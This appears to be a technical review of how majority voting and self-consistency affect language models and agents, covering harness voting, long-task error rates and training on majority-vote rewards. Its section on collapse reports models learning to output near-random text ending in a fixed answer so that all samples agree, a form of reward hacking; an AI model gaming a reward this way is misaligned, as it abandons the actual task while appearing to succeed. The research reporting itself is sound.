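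Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' answers in amounts of money are as consistent with one another as their rankings. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences regarding flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They then asked for the most the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

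Suppose room X costs $150 and room Y costs $190, and the model estimates on average that the user would pay up to $200 for X and $260 for Y. The user would gain $50 from X and $70 from Y, so the price of Y could rise by $20 before the two were equally good. If the model's average answer to a direct question about what price change would make the rooms equally good is that Y must become $10 cheaper, that answer implies X is the better choice, while the separate estimates imply Y is.

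Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times. They describe reply i to question c as

Y_i(c) = m(c) + δ(c) + ε_i(c)

where m(c) is the answer implied by the best-fitting utility function, δ(c) is a lasting departure from it and ε_i(c) is the noise in one reply. Averaging 15 replies cuts the typical noise to about a quarter, but it leaves δ(c) unchanged.

For every model, these lasting departures were large enough for the researchers to reject the hypothesis that a single utility function explained its answers. The best-fitting function was typically off by 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1–12.5% of comparisons.

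The test is stricter than the one in *Utility Engineering*, since amounts can disagree even when they imply the same ranking. It also measures models' estimates of what a user wants, which may differ from their own preferences. People give inconsistent prices too, and the study had no human participants for comparison. But the study shows that a harness can average away the noise in every answer and still end up with contradictory prices for the same room.

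### How random individuals can look orderly together

In the discursive dilemma, majority voting combines samples that are each consistent into a set of answers that is inconsistent. Economists have long known of the opposite effect, in which individuals who behave at random produce orderly behavior in aggregate.

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker imagined households that choose at random among the things they can afford. Suppose each household splits $12 between bread and milk at random, with every split equally likely. On average, the households spend $6 on bread, which buys six loaves at $1 each or three at $2. Average demand falls as the price rises, as textbooks predict for rational shoppers, although no household has tried to save money.

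The average household appears to maximise a utility function, although that function describes none of the individual households. If M is income and p is the price of bread, average demand for bread is M/(2p). A shopper maximising the number of loaves times the number of pints of milk would buy exactly that amount.

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) found a similar effect in simulated markets. The computer traders made random bids and offers, but a rule stopped buyers from paying more than an item was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it cost them. These markets achieved almost all the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets with human traders. Without the rule, the random traders did worse and prices swung widely. Much of the order came from the rule and the structure of the market.

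Becker's effect doesn't explain the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*, because the forced choices had no budget, and coin flips without a budget produce many cycles. The effect matters more when interpreting agents that work within limits set by their software. Suppose an agent keeps randomly chosen files until it fills a 10-gigabyte quota. If every file doubles in size, it will keep about half as many. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the agent weighs each file's value against its size, even though it chooses at random and the quota causes the drop.

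A prompt can also make a model's choices consistent. In the hotel study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to act as a student and choose the most budget-friendly room, and price alone then predicted all of its choices. But this preference for cheap rooms came from the instructions.

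## Voting when an agent has to act

When an agent acts on an answer, it changes the situation it faces next. If five samples vote on whether to delete an old file, a wrong vote does no harm by itself, but a deletion that follows the vote may be permanent. A harness can pool samples before each action, over whole plans before the agent starts, or over finished runs in separate copies of the environment.

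### Where a harness can pool samples

To vote before each action, the harness gives every sample the same description of the current situation, collects the proposed actions and carries out only the winner. The actions don't have to be reversible or simulated, because the losing proposals are never carried out. But the harness must be able to inspect the situation without changing it, and the situation must stay the same until the vote is over.

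Counting votes is easy for structured actions, such as a command and a file name, because a program can check whether two of them match. Free text, such as an email, almost never matches word for word. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a classifier, which could be another language model, to decide which outputs mean the same thing. The classifier's categories then affect the result. For example, a classifier that groups actions by whether they remove a file from its folder would count votes for archiving the file together with votes for deleting it.

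Each vote must also reflect earlier actions. Suppose a file has three copies, and every sample's plan is to keep one copy, chosen at random, and delete the other two. Two thirds of the samples would then delete any given copy. If the harness runs a separate vote on each copy without reporting earlier deletions, votes with many samples will almost certainly delete all three, although every sample's plan was to keep one.

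Voting on whole plans avoids this problem, because all the steps of the winning plan come from one sample. The actions don't have to be reversible here either, but each plan depends on a forecast of what the agent will find. If the archive drive turns out to be full, the agent needs a new plan. Plans also rarely match word for word. A harness could reduce each plan to its intended outcome, such as a list of the files that will remain, and count the outcomes, or it could use a selector to score the plans, as in best-of-n.

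To choose among finished runs, the harness copies the disk several times, lets one run work in each copy, and applies one of the results to the real disk. This works only if the harness can copy the environment and the runs can't affect anything outside their copies. If a run emails the file's owner, discarding its copy of the disk doesn't undo the email. The real disk must also stay unchanged until the harness applies the chosen result, or that result may no longer fit.

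Software development suits this method well because each run can work in its own copy of the code and produce a patch that nobody has to accept. The harness can match patches by behavior, such as which tests they pass. Meyerson and colleagues note that coding systems often take a majority vote over the outputs of complete programs. Where no test exists, a model may have to judge the runs, and the study of judges for research agents found that judging was harder when it required comparing long records.

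### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability 0.01, and any error ruins the task. The probability of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the harness instead takes a majority of three independent votes at each step, a step goes wrong only when at least two votes are wrong, which has probability

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003

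The probability of success is then (1 − 0.0003)^100, or about 97%.

This assumes that every step is equally hard. But some steps may expose a weakness in the model that all its samples share. Suppose the model always gets one step in 200 wrong and errs 0.5% of the time on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but voting helps much less. The table shows the probability of completing 100 randomly chosen steps, with an average error rate of 1% in every row.

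| Steps the model always gets wrong | One sample per step | Vote of three | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| 1 in 200 | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 37% | 37% |

These are averages over many tasks. A task that contains one of the impossible steps fails every time, however many votes the harness takes. Voting also lowers the chance of success on a step where the model makes the same mistake more than half the time, as it does with single questions.

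The same agent succeeds less often when whole runs are pooled instead of individual steps. With independent errors of 1% per step, at least one of five complete runs succeeds 90% of the time, so a harness with a perfect test would succeed that often. Without a test, a vote over the five final results would be right only 26% of the time if all failures ended in the same way, and about 66% if every failure ended differently. The five runs take 500 steps, whereas voting over three samples at each of 100 steps takes 300 and succeeds 97% of the time, because it removes errors before they can affect later steps.

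All these figures treat every error as fatal. Many real agents can notice a failed command and try again, so a 1% error rate need not be so damaging.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested step-by-step voting on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

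A model that writes out the whole solution in one run usually fails much earlier. In *Lost in Context* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the puzzles with five disks, 55% of those with eight and 2% of those with twelve. If any mistake spoils the attempt, the results for eight and twelve disks imply an error about once every 400 to 1,000 moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a ten-disk version in which models were given the algorithm and had to write out its first moves. The decline in accuracy fitted a build-up of small random errors, which voting can correct.

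Cognizant (2025), the company whose AI lab led the million-step experiment, presents it as a test of whether changing how the work is organised could overcome this limit. The system, called MAKER, repeats four steps for every move:

1. Send the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. Ask for one move and the position that results.
2. Discard any reply that is too long or wrongly formatted.
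3. Keep sampling until one answer, meaning a move together with its resulting position, has k more votes than any other.
4. Put the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

If the model gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is because each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins can be paired with one in which every vote is swapped and the wrong answer wins. The first has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the overall odds of a right decision.

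The probability of completing a task of s steps without error is the probability of getting a single step right, raised to the power s. With 20 disks and a 1% error rate per vote, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of an error-free solution, and a lead of four gives 99%. At a 0.1% error rate, a lead of three gives 99.9%. If p is the probability that a single vote is right, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a right decision by p/(1 − p), so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

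Splitting the task into single moves keeps the cost of voting down. If each reply covered m moves, the votes would have to match on all m, and the paper's formula implies that the cost would rise by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1). With a 1% error rate per move (p = 0.99) and the same required lead, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

The researchers first estimated error rates and costs for several models on samples of individual moves. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, and set k to 3 to give the full task at least a 95% chance of success. By their estimate, choosing this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable. The first reply at each step used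 a temperature of 0, and the others used 0.1.

The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. It needed at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Extra rounds of voting added little to that total because so few moves needed them. One perfect run is consistent with the predicted success rate of at least 95%, but can't confirm it.

### Discarding suspect replies

The rule for discarding replies is based on the idea that a confused model often produces long or badly formatted text. The error rate was about 0.1% for short replies but rose to around 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. In the final run, the system rejected replies of more than 750 tokens and rejected badly formatted ones instead of trying to repair them.

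Rejecting long replies hardly changed the average error rate, because such replies were rare. It helped more by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been equally likely on every move, the whole puzzle should have had at most one or two such moves. It had many more when the length limit was generous and a program repaired bad formatting.

Move 10,241 is an example of such a shared weakness. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies instead moved disk 13, because the model had read the list of disks on another peg from the wrong end and mistaken the largest disk, at the bottom, for the top one. The vote needed 18 valid replies. The wrong replies also differed on where disk 13 ended up, so the harness counted them as two different answers, splitting the votes for the wrong move.

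An earlier check had not revealed moves like this. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice, as expected if errors are independent. But a check of that size would probably miss a problem that affects one move in 100,000. Such a problem would still occur about ten times in the full puzzle.

### What the prompt and the harness supplied

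The prompt contained the complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that uses a different disk. This simple rule solves the puzzle for any even number of disks.

The harness supplied the rest of the structure. It divided the work into single moves, carried the position from one call to the next, and rejected any position in which the 20 disks did not each appear exactly once. In each call, the model only had to apply the rule and write down the new position. The million-move sequence stayed coherent because the harness repeated the same instruction and corrected the errors.

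Meyerson and colleagues say they did this deliberately, to test whether models can carry out a plan separately from whether they can invent one. They also report that models usually suggest the same strategy when not given one. Perhaps gpt-4.1-mini could have supplied the plan itself, but the million-step run did not test that.

A smaller experiment in the same paper left more of the planning to the model. The harness prompted gpt-4.1-mini to split a multiplication problem into two simpler problems and a way of combining their answers, and then to split those problems further. Other calls to the model voted on the proposed splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

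Here the model had to find the steps, although the harness still fixed the form of each split. Multiplication also has standard methods that appear in many textbooks. There appears to be no published test of the approach on a long task whose steps nobody could have listed in advance, such as investigating an unfamiliar fault in a computer system.

### When the model gets the same step wrong every time

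Step-by-step voting can fail on a puzzle with a much shorter solution than 20-disk Hanoi, even when the prompt includes the strategy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests it on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces in a row must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 255 for n = 15. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with both models set to low reasoning effort.

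| Model and puzzle size | One sample per move | Vote on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle almost every time at n = 16 but never at n = 15. Length can't explain the failure at n = 15, because the n = 16 puzzle has more moves. At n = 15 the model got a few moves wrong more than half the time, so voting made those mistakes more likely. On most other moves the error rate was close to zero.

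The mistakes usually came from miscounting a long row of pieces of the same colour when writing out the new board, not from choosing a bad move. An agent working on a real computer would often avoid this kind of error because it can read the new state of the disk from the computer. But the agent would have its own weaknesses, and a few steps that it consistently gets wrong would have the same effect.

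LEAD, the method Pushkin and Abbé propose, first takes several independent votes on the next move and accepts the result if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current board and the previous one. The harness discards predictions that contradict moves it has already made. It then takes votes on the next move from the remaining predictions until one answer leads by three.

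Looking ahead helps because a move that is hard to predict from one starting point can be easy from another. When GPT-5.2 predicted eight moves at a time, it got the hardest move at n = 15 right in 50% of samples that began at that move, 74% of those that began one move earlier and 100% of those that began two moves earlier. Using predictions from different starting points varies the prompt as well as the random draws, so it can correct some errors that repeated sampling from one prompt does not.

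The improvement requires extra computation. At n = 12, an attempt with o4-mini used about 5.6 million tokens with LEAD, compared with 1.3 million for voting on each move. LEAD also accepts a wrong move if all the first-stage votes agree on it. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that the researchers raised the number of first-stage votes to 70.

The hard moves differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models might help. Like Meyerson and colleagues, they gave the models the strategy. LEAD also requires the model to predict the results of its moves, which is much easier on a puzzle board than in a task where a web page or another person may respond unexpectedly.

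### Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

A user who depends on an agent every day may care less about pass@k, which needs only one success, than about pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

Researchers can estimate it for a task from N runs with c successes as

C(c, k) / C(N, k)

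which is the share of k-sized groups of runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, pass@2 is 100%, since any two runs include a success, but pass^2 is only 60%.

Agents with the same average success rate on a set of tasks can have different pass^k scores. An agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^8 of about 17%, while one that always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. Voting would greatly help the first agent but not the second.

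Voting at each step can therefore greatly increase pass^k. In the 100-step example with independent errors, it raises the probability of eight successes in a row from about 0.03% to 79%. An agent that fails every run gets zero on pass^k, but would get a perfect mark on the consistency score used by Rabanser and colleagues.

Rabanser and colleagues found that real agents vary from run to run. This variation seems to matter more on longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues ran three models many times on SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixing reported software faults, and recorded which unit tests each run passed. For all three models, error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variation between runs, was higher on tasks that took more actions.

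Harder tasks usually take more actions, which could explain that pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each task's runs into those with more actions than usual and those with fewer. The longer runs had higher error-incoherence, although both groups had similar average scores. This comparison controls for the task but doesn't prove that extra actions cause the variation, since a run may be long because something has already gone wrong.

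Agents can also follow different routes to the same result. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, compare the sequences of actions that agents take when the same task is presented in different ways. They separate changes in which tools an agent uses from changes in the order it uses them, and propose giving more weight to differences near the end of a run, when the agent should have finished exploring.

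Raj and colleagues tested agents on software repair, data transformation and calls to software functions. They changed either the instructions, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text, or the working environment, such as by renaming variables or adding unnecessary tools. They report that agents that coped well with reworded instructions were often fragile when the environment changed, and that high accuracy could hide large differences in how agents worked.

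Differences between runs aren't always failures, since two runs may repair the same fault in different ways. But they make it harder to vote on individual actions. If half the runs start by reading the error log and half by running the tests, the vote on the first action is split only because both are sensible ways to begin.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Hägele and colleagues argue that pooling is impractical for agents that act in the world, because the world usually can't be reset between attempts. Variation builds up over a run unless something corrects it, and an agent often can't undo actions caused by earlier noise. This matters for their broader conclusions because pooling reduced error-incoherence in their experiment, which used exam questions.

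The objection is right about pooling whole runs on a live system, since five runs can't each delete the only copy of a file and then compare results. But a harness can still pool candidate plans, patches or actions and vote before committing to one. *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability* makes this reply to Hägele and colleagues. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written work, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. MAKER, for example, compares several proposed moves before adopting one.

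MAKER took no irreversible actions, however. Its moves were text that changed nothing outside the program, and a player can undo any move in Towers of Hanoi. The experiment shows that voting can keep errors out of a long sequence of moves, but not that an agent can recover from an error that voting misses.

The post also distinguishes external irreversibility, such as a sent email, from what it calls epistemic irreversibility, in which an agent adopts a wrong belief early in a run and interprets everything afterwards based on it. Voting before each action does not solve the second problem, because all the samples at a later step are generated from the same record of the run and share any mistake in it.

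Suppose an agent takes notes on the files in a folder, and 5% of the time it wrongly notes that the owner no longer needs them. Each later sample votes to delete a needed file 10% of the time if the notes are correct and 90% of the time if they contain the error.

| Rule for deleting a file | Wrong deletion with correct notes | Wrong deletion with the false note | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 10% | 90% | 14% |
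| Majority of five | 0.9% | 99% | 5.8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% | 3.0% |

The majority vote more than halves the overall risk, but it makes deletion almost certain once the false note is in the record. More votes can't bring the risk below 5%, because that is how often the notes are wrong. To lower it further, the harness would have to take a vote on the notes when the agent writes them, or have fresh samples read the original files before anything is deleted.

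Requiring all five votes to agree before the agent deletes a file further reduces the risk of wrongly deleting it. Wrongly keeping a file is a less serious mistake because the agent can delete it later. However, if each sample independently votes for a justified deletion 90% of the time, the stricter rule blocks 41% of justified deletions.

A harness can save most of its votes for steps that are hard to undo. Reading a file or drafting an email rarely needs five votes, but deleting the file or sending the email may justify many more. The harness can also make some actions reversible, for example by keeping files in a holding folder for a month before deleting them. This gives the agent or its user time to find out if every vote relied on a false note.

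## When voting moves inside the product or into the weights

A vote is easy to spot when an engineer's own harness counts it, but much harder when a developer runs several attempts and returns only one reply, or when training on past votes has changed the model itself.

### Products that make several attempts

Some products sold under the name of a model are ensembles. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think, OpenAI's GPT-5 pro and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy each ran several lines of reasoning on a question in parallel and returned one answer, which looks to the customer like a single sample.

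The answer alone doesn't show how the system combined the attempts. The system may have counted votes, scored the attempts with a selector, or given them all to another call to the model to write a new answer. The method matters because that call, unlike a vote, can return an answer that no attempt contains.

Repeating the request measures the consistency of the product, not of the model inside it. Suppose a product takes a majority vote over 25 samples from a model that answers "delete" 60% of the time and "keep" otherwise. Customers will see "delete" in 85% of replies. If a customer's harness then takes the majority of five replies, it will return "delete" 97% of the time. Its log will show five answers, although the product drew 125 samples from the model.

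Benchmark scores are ambiguous for the same reason. If a product internally ran the 512-sample vote that raised GPT-OSS-120B from 78.9% to 92.9% on HMMT 2025, its developer could truthfully report 92.9% for one reply per question. To compare that score fairly with another model's, readers would need to know how many attempts went into each reply, or at least how much computation was used.

These products don't change the model's weights, so anyone who can call the model directly will still find the 60–40 split, but training on votes changes the split.

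### Training on the winning answers

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained PaLM-540B on its own majority answers. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample 32 chains of reasoning for each training question.
2. Take a majority vote over the final answers.
3. Keep every chain that ends in the winning answer and discard the rest.
4. Write each chain in four formats, with and without worked examples in the prompt and with and without the reasoning in the output.
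5. Train the model to produce these outputs.

No step checks the answers against an answer key. In one of the paper's examples, two chains calculate a restaurant bill as $108 and a third gets $96 because it leaves out the appetizer. The method keeps the two correct chains, but if two had made that mistake, it would have kept those instead.

Training raised PaLM's voted accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1%. Huang and colleagues report that across the six datasets they tested, a single output from the trained model did about as well as, or better than, a vote over the original model's outputs.

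*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) instead trains on pairs of responses, one with the most common answer and one with a less common answer, to make the first more likely relative to the second. Pairs whose answers tie in the vote have no effect. On every dataset, the winning answer's share of the votes rose with each round of training. The paper suggests three reasons: the model became more accurate, this kind of training reduces variety in general, and the results of voting passed into single samples.

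### Using the vote as a reward

Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used agreement with the majority as that reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, repeats four steps:

1. Sample 64 outputs for a question and find the most common answer.
2. Give each output a reward of 1 if it has that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
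3. Adjust the weights to make the rewarded outputs more likely, using 32 of the 64 outputs.
4. Draw new samples from the changed model and vote again.

They trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. The table shows the average accuracy of single samples.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
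| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning mode, AIME 2024 | 26.9% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, AIME 2024 | 51.7% | 69.2% |

In a separate comparison, single samples from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on average than a vote over 64 samples from the original model, on every benchmark compared. On AMC, a set of competition problems, single samples from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training scored more than 20 points higher than a vote over 16 samples from the same model before training.

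A model can become more accurate than the majority votes it learned from. Zuo and colleagues point out that the votes improve too, because each round uses the latest weights. What the model learns on one question can change the majority answer on another.

Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its outputs on the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. A model that already finishes its answers would have less to gain from this.

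In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison by comparing majority votes before and after similar training on the test questions. The improvement was noticeable but fairly small. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be that the trained model can get from one sample what previously required a vote across many.

### How the answer distribution sharpens

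He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out why this training favours whichever answer is already most common. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training went all the way to the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty, the new probability would be

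p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Each round of actual training moves the odds in the same direction, but only part of the way.

Suppose each round doubles the odds of "delete" in the file example.

| Rounds of training | Delete | Keep | Move to archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
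| 5 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

After five rounds, a single sample is about as steady as a vote over 20 samples from the original model. But if the right answer was "keep", the share of single samples that are right has fallen from 20% to 1%, and error-incoherence has fallen from 0.20 to 0.01. The model's weights now produce the same consistent wrong answer that voting previously produced outside the model.

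He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

When two answers are nearly tied, chance can decide which one training reinforces. If "delete" has a probability of 0.55 and "keep" has 0.45, a vote over five samples picks "keep" 41% of the time. Rewarding "keep" then makes it more likely to win the next vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling error from the error that remains when the model's most probable answer is wrong. More samples reduce the sampling error, but the remaining error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

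He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems. On 22 of them, training only made the model's initial answer firmer, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, it changed whether the answer was right. The training rewarded confident text rather than agreement with a vote, so the results support the general idea of sharpening but don't measure how often training with voting rewards corrects a mistake.

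### Accurate rewards for wrong answers

Zuo and colleagues found that majority voting can produce mostly correct rewards even when the majority answer is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the majority was wrong, most of the wrong outputs gave a different answer from the majority, so they correctly received a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call these cases "lucky hits".

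That 92% makes the training signal look safer than it is. Suppose 32 outputs include five with the same wrong answer, three with the right answer and 24 with different wrong answers. The five win the vote and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The reward is correct for 24 of the 32 outputs, or 75%, but all five outputs that got a reward of 1 are wrong.

The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here the five outputs with the winning answer get a weight of about +2.3, and the rest, including the three right ones, get −0.4. Training on this question therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer and away from the right one. Lucky hits can still help overall by discouraging scattered errors, but they don't stop training from penalising a right answer that is in the minority.

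A majority label also does not record how close the vote was, a loss that *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises. A vote of 33 to 31 produces the same label as a vote of 64 to 0, although the first is much weaker evidence of what the model usually answers.

### When agreement replaces the task

Sharpening alone would leave the model with a different most common answer for each question. With longer training, a model can start giving the same answer to different questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority rewards on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 maths problems. At first, its accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did when they trained with the correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while the agreement reward jumped.

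The model's outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the highest possible reward because all the samples agree, even though the model is no longer answering the questions.

Poor settings don't seem to explain the collapse. He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and strength of the penalty, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable combination they found, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

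The size of the training set mattered more. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon answers each question the same way every time. All the rewards for a question are then equal, so nothing is left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, and giving every question the same answer becomes an easy way to earn the reward.

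Stability doesn't mean the model has learned the right answers. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer before training was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority was wrong on all of them, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Sharpening may have helped on those tests because the model's most common answers were more often right. An improved test score is therefore poor evidence that the answers used for training were correct.

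Agreement can also become misleading without a full collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority labels with correct labels for training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. The majority's share of the votes grew much faster with majority labels, but accuracy was no higher.

The effect of training on majority votes depends heavily on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority rewards gave lasting improvements only to models with extra training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while but collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps. These experiments all used small open models, so they don't show how long a frontier model could train on its own votes before a similar collapse.

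*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after majority rewards caused a collapse on maths problems, scores on code and general-knowledge tests stayed about the same. The paper suggests that the model had learned to put a fixed wrong answer in the answer box while its reasoning stayed mostly intact. Shafayat and colleagues instead saw random text, so collapse may take more than one form.

### Attempts to prevent collapse

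Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, equal in size to 1% of DAPO. They also took the majority labels from the original model and kept them fixed, which made training more stable and gave similar accuracy. They also tried training only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to what training on the full set with correct answers achieved. They could identify these easy problems without an answer key by how strongly the original samples agreed.

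Fixed labels prevent the model from changing its own target, but they keep any mistakes from the original votes. Choosing questions with strong agreement can also keep mistakes, because GPT-4.1's samples often agreed on wrong answers to graduate-level science questions.

Other methods change which answers earn a reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires a stricter consensus before it labels an answer right, and also labels some answers wrong. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions where the vote is unreliable, and report matching or beating the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, cautions that these safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answer distribution.

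Outside checks can break that link. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check candidate answers, so a popular wrong answer doesn't necessarily win. In a simpler check by He and colleagues, a model judged its own solutions in a separate prompt on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse. But checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution, and many decisions by agents have no such easy check.

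Rahman and colleagues instead trained Llama3.2-3B before any voting began, first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The model then improved under majority rewards, whereas the standard instruction-trained version had not. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

### Does the consistency carry over?

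Accuracy gains can carry over to new tests. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and found large improvements on the others. Huang and colleagues also saw gains on datasets left out of training. But these results measure accuracy on new tasks, not whether repeated samples agree more often.

Training on one wording of a question doesn't guarantee the same answer to another. If the majority answer to the file question is "delete" in one wording and "keep" in another, training toward each majority separately makes the model contradict itself more consistently. *Co-rewarding* also rewards an answer for matching the majority on a reworded question. *RobustFlow* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents. It groups different wordings of a request, finds one good sequence of steps for the group, and trains the model to prefer that sequence for every wording. It uses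 agreement only to choose between sequences that work equally well.

Making the answers to different questions fit together is harder. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose replacing one answer at a time, sampling each new answer given the current answers to all the other questions. Over many rounds, this favours sets of answers that are likely together under the model. For example, if the agent has accepted that a file is a duplicate and that nobody has opened it for a year, the model should assign a high probability to both claims being true.

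Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this is the best method of its kind for generalising from a few correct answers to many unlabelled questions. But answers can fit together because they share a mistake. Giving the same answer to every question might also score well, since each repetition makes the next easier to predict. In the theory, the score also includes accuracy on questions with known answers, which guards against this.

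Long runs remain largely untested. Zuo and colleagues left agent tasks to future work, and the majority-reward experiments described here used questions with short final answers. Sharpening could help an agent at steps where its usual choice is right, just as a vote before each action could.

At steps where the usual choice is wrong, sharpening could make recovery harder. In the file example, "keep" fell from 20% of samples to 1% after five rounds of training, so the chance of getting at least one "keep" in five samples fell from 67% to 5%. A harness with a perfect selector could often have corrected the original model's mistake, but could rarely correct the trained model's.

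## Whose coherence it is: the weights, the run, the selector or the whole system

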